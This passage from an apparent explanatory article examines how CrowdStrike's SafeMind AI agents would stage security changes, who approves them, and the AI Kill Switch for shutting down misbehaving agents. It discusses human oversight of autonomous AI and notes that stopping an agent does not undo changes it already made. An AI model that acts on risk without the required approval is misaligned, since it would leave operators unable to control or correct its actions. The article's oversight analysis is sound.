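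Staged release is very good at catching errors like the one in 2024, which almost any Windows computer in a first test group would have revealed. If CrowdStrike had first sent that update to 1% of the affected machines, it might have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million.

A staged rollout works less well for errors that affect only a few machines. Suppose a change breaks 20 payroll servers on a network of 20,000 machines. A random first group of 200 has about an 82% chance of including none of those servers, so the first group should be chosen to include every important type of machine. A rule that misses attacks is even harder to catch this way, because nothing visible goes wrong.

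### Who approves a change

CrowdStrike has not explained how human approval works in SafeMind. In the launch release, it says the harnesses "can autonomously act on risk", but not which actions they can take or whether a person must approve them first. The harness sets permissions, so CrowdStrike could make it require approval for some actions. NVIDIA advises keeping experts in control, but that advice comes from the companies' trial and may not describe the product.

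Alspach doesn't mention who approves the fixes in Agentic Adversary Emulation. Another product announced that week, the AI Kill Switch, shuts down a customer's AI agents if they go wrong. AJ Shipley, CrowdStrike's chief product officer, said of the shutdown, "A human makes that decision." But stopping an agent does not reverse the changes it has already made.

CrowdStrike seems to want security operations to become more autonomous over time. *AI control plane emerges as George Kurtz details SafeMind* (Villamil, 2026) reports that Kurtz discussed full autonomy for security operations centers, the teams that watch for attacks. Fryberger, whose firm plans to bring SafeMind to critical infrastructure, told CRN, "You're not going to replace the human at the end."

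Approval only helps if the person has the time and information to judge the change. Someone who must review 200 changes in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and will probably start accepting them by habit. It would make more sense to let SafeMind deploy silent rules without approval and require it only for changes that could interrupt work. The approver should see which machines a change affects, what normal work it could stop and how to reverse it.

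Even a careful reviewer would probably have approved the July 2024 update, because the rule looked valid and the fault was in how the sensor handled it. Customers with early access should therefore ask CrowdStrike how it stages SafeMind's changes and how quickly it can reverse them, as well as who approves them.
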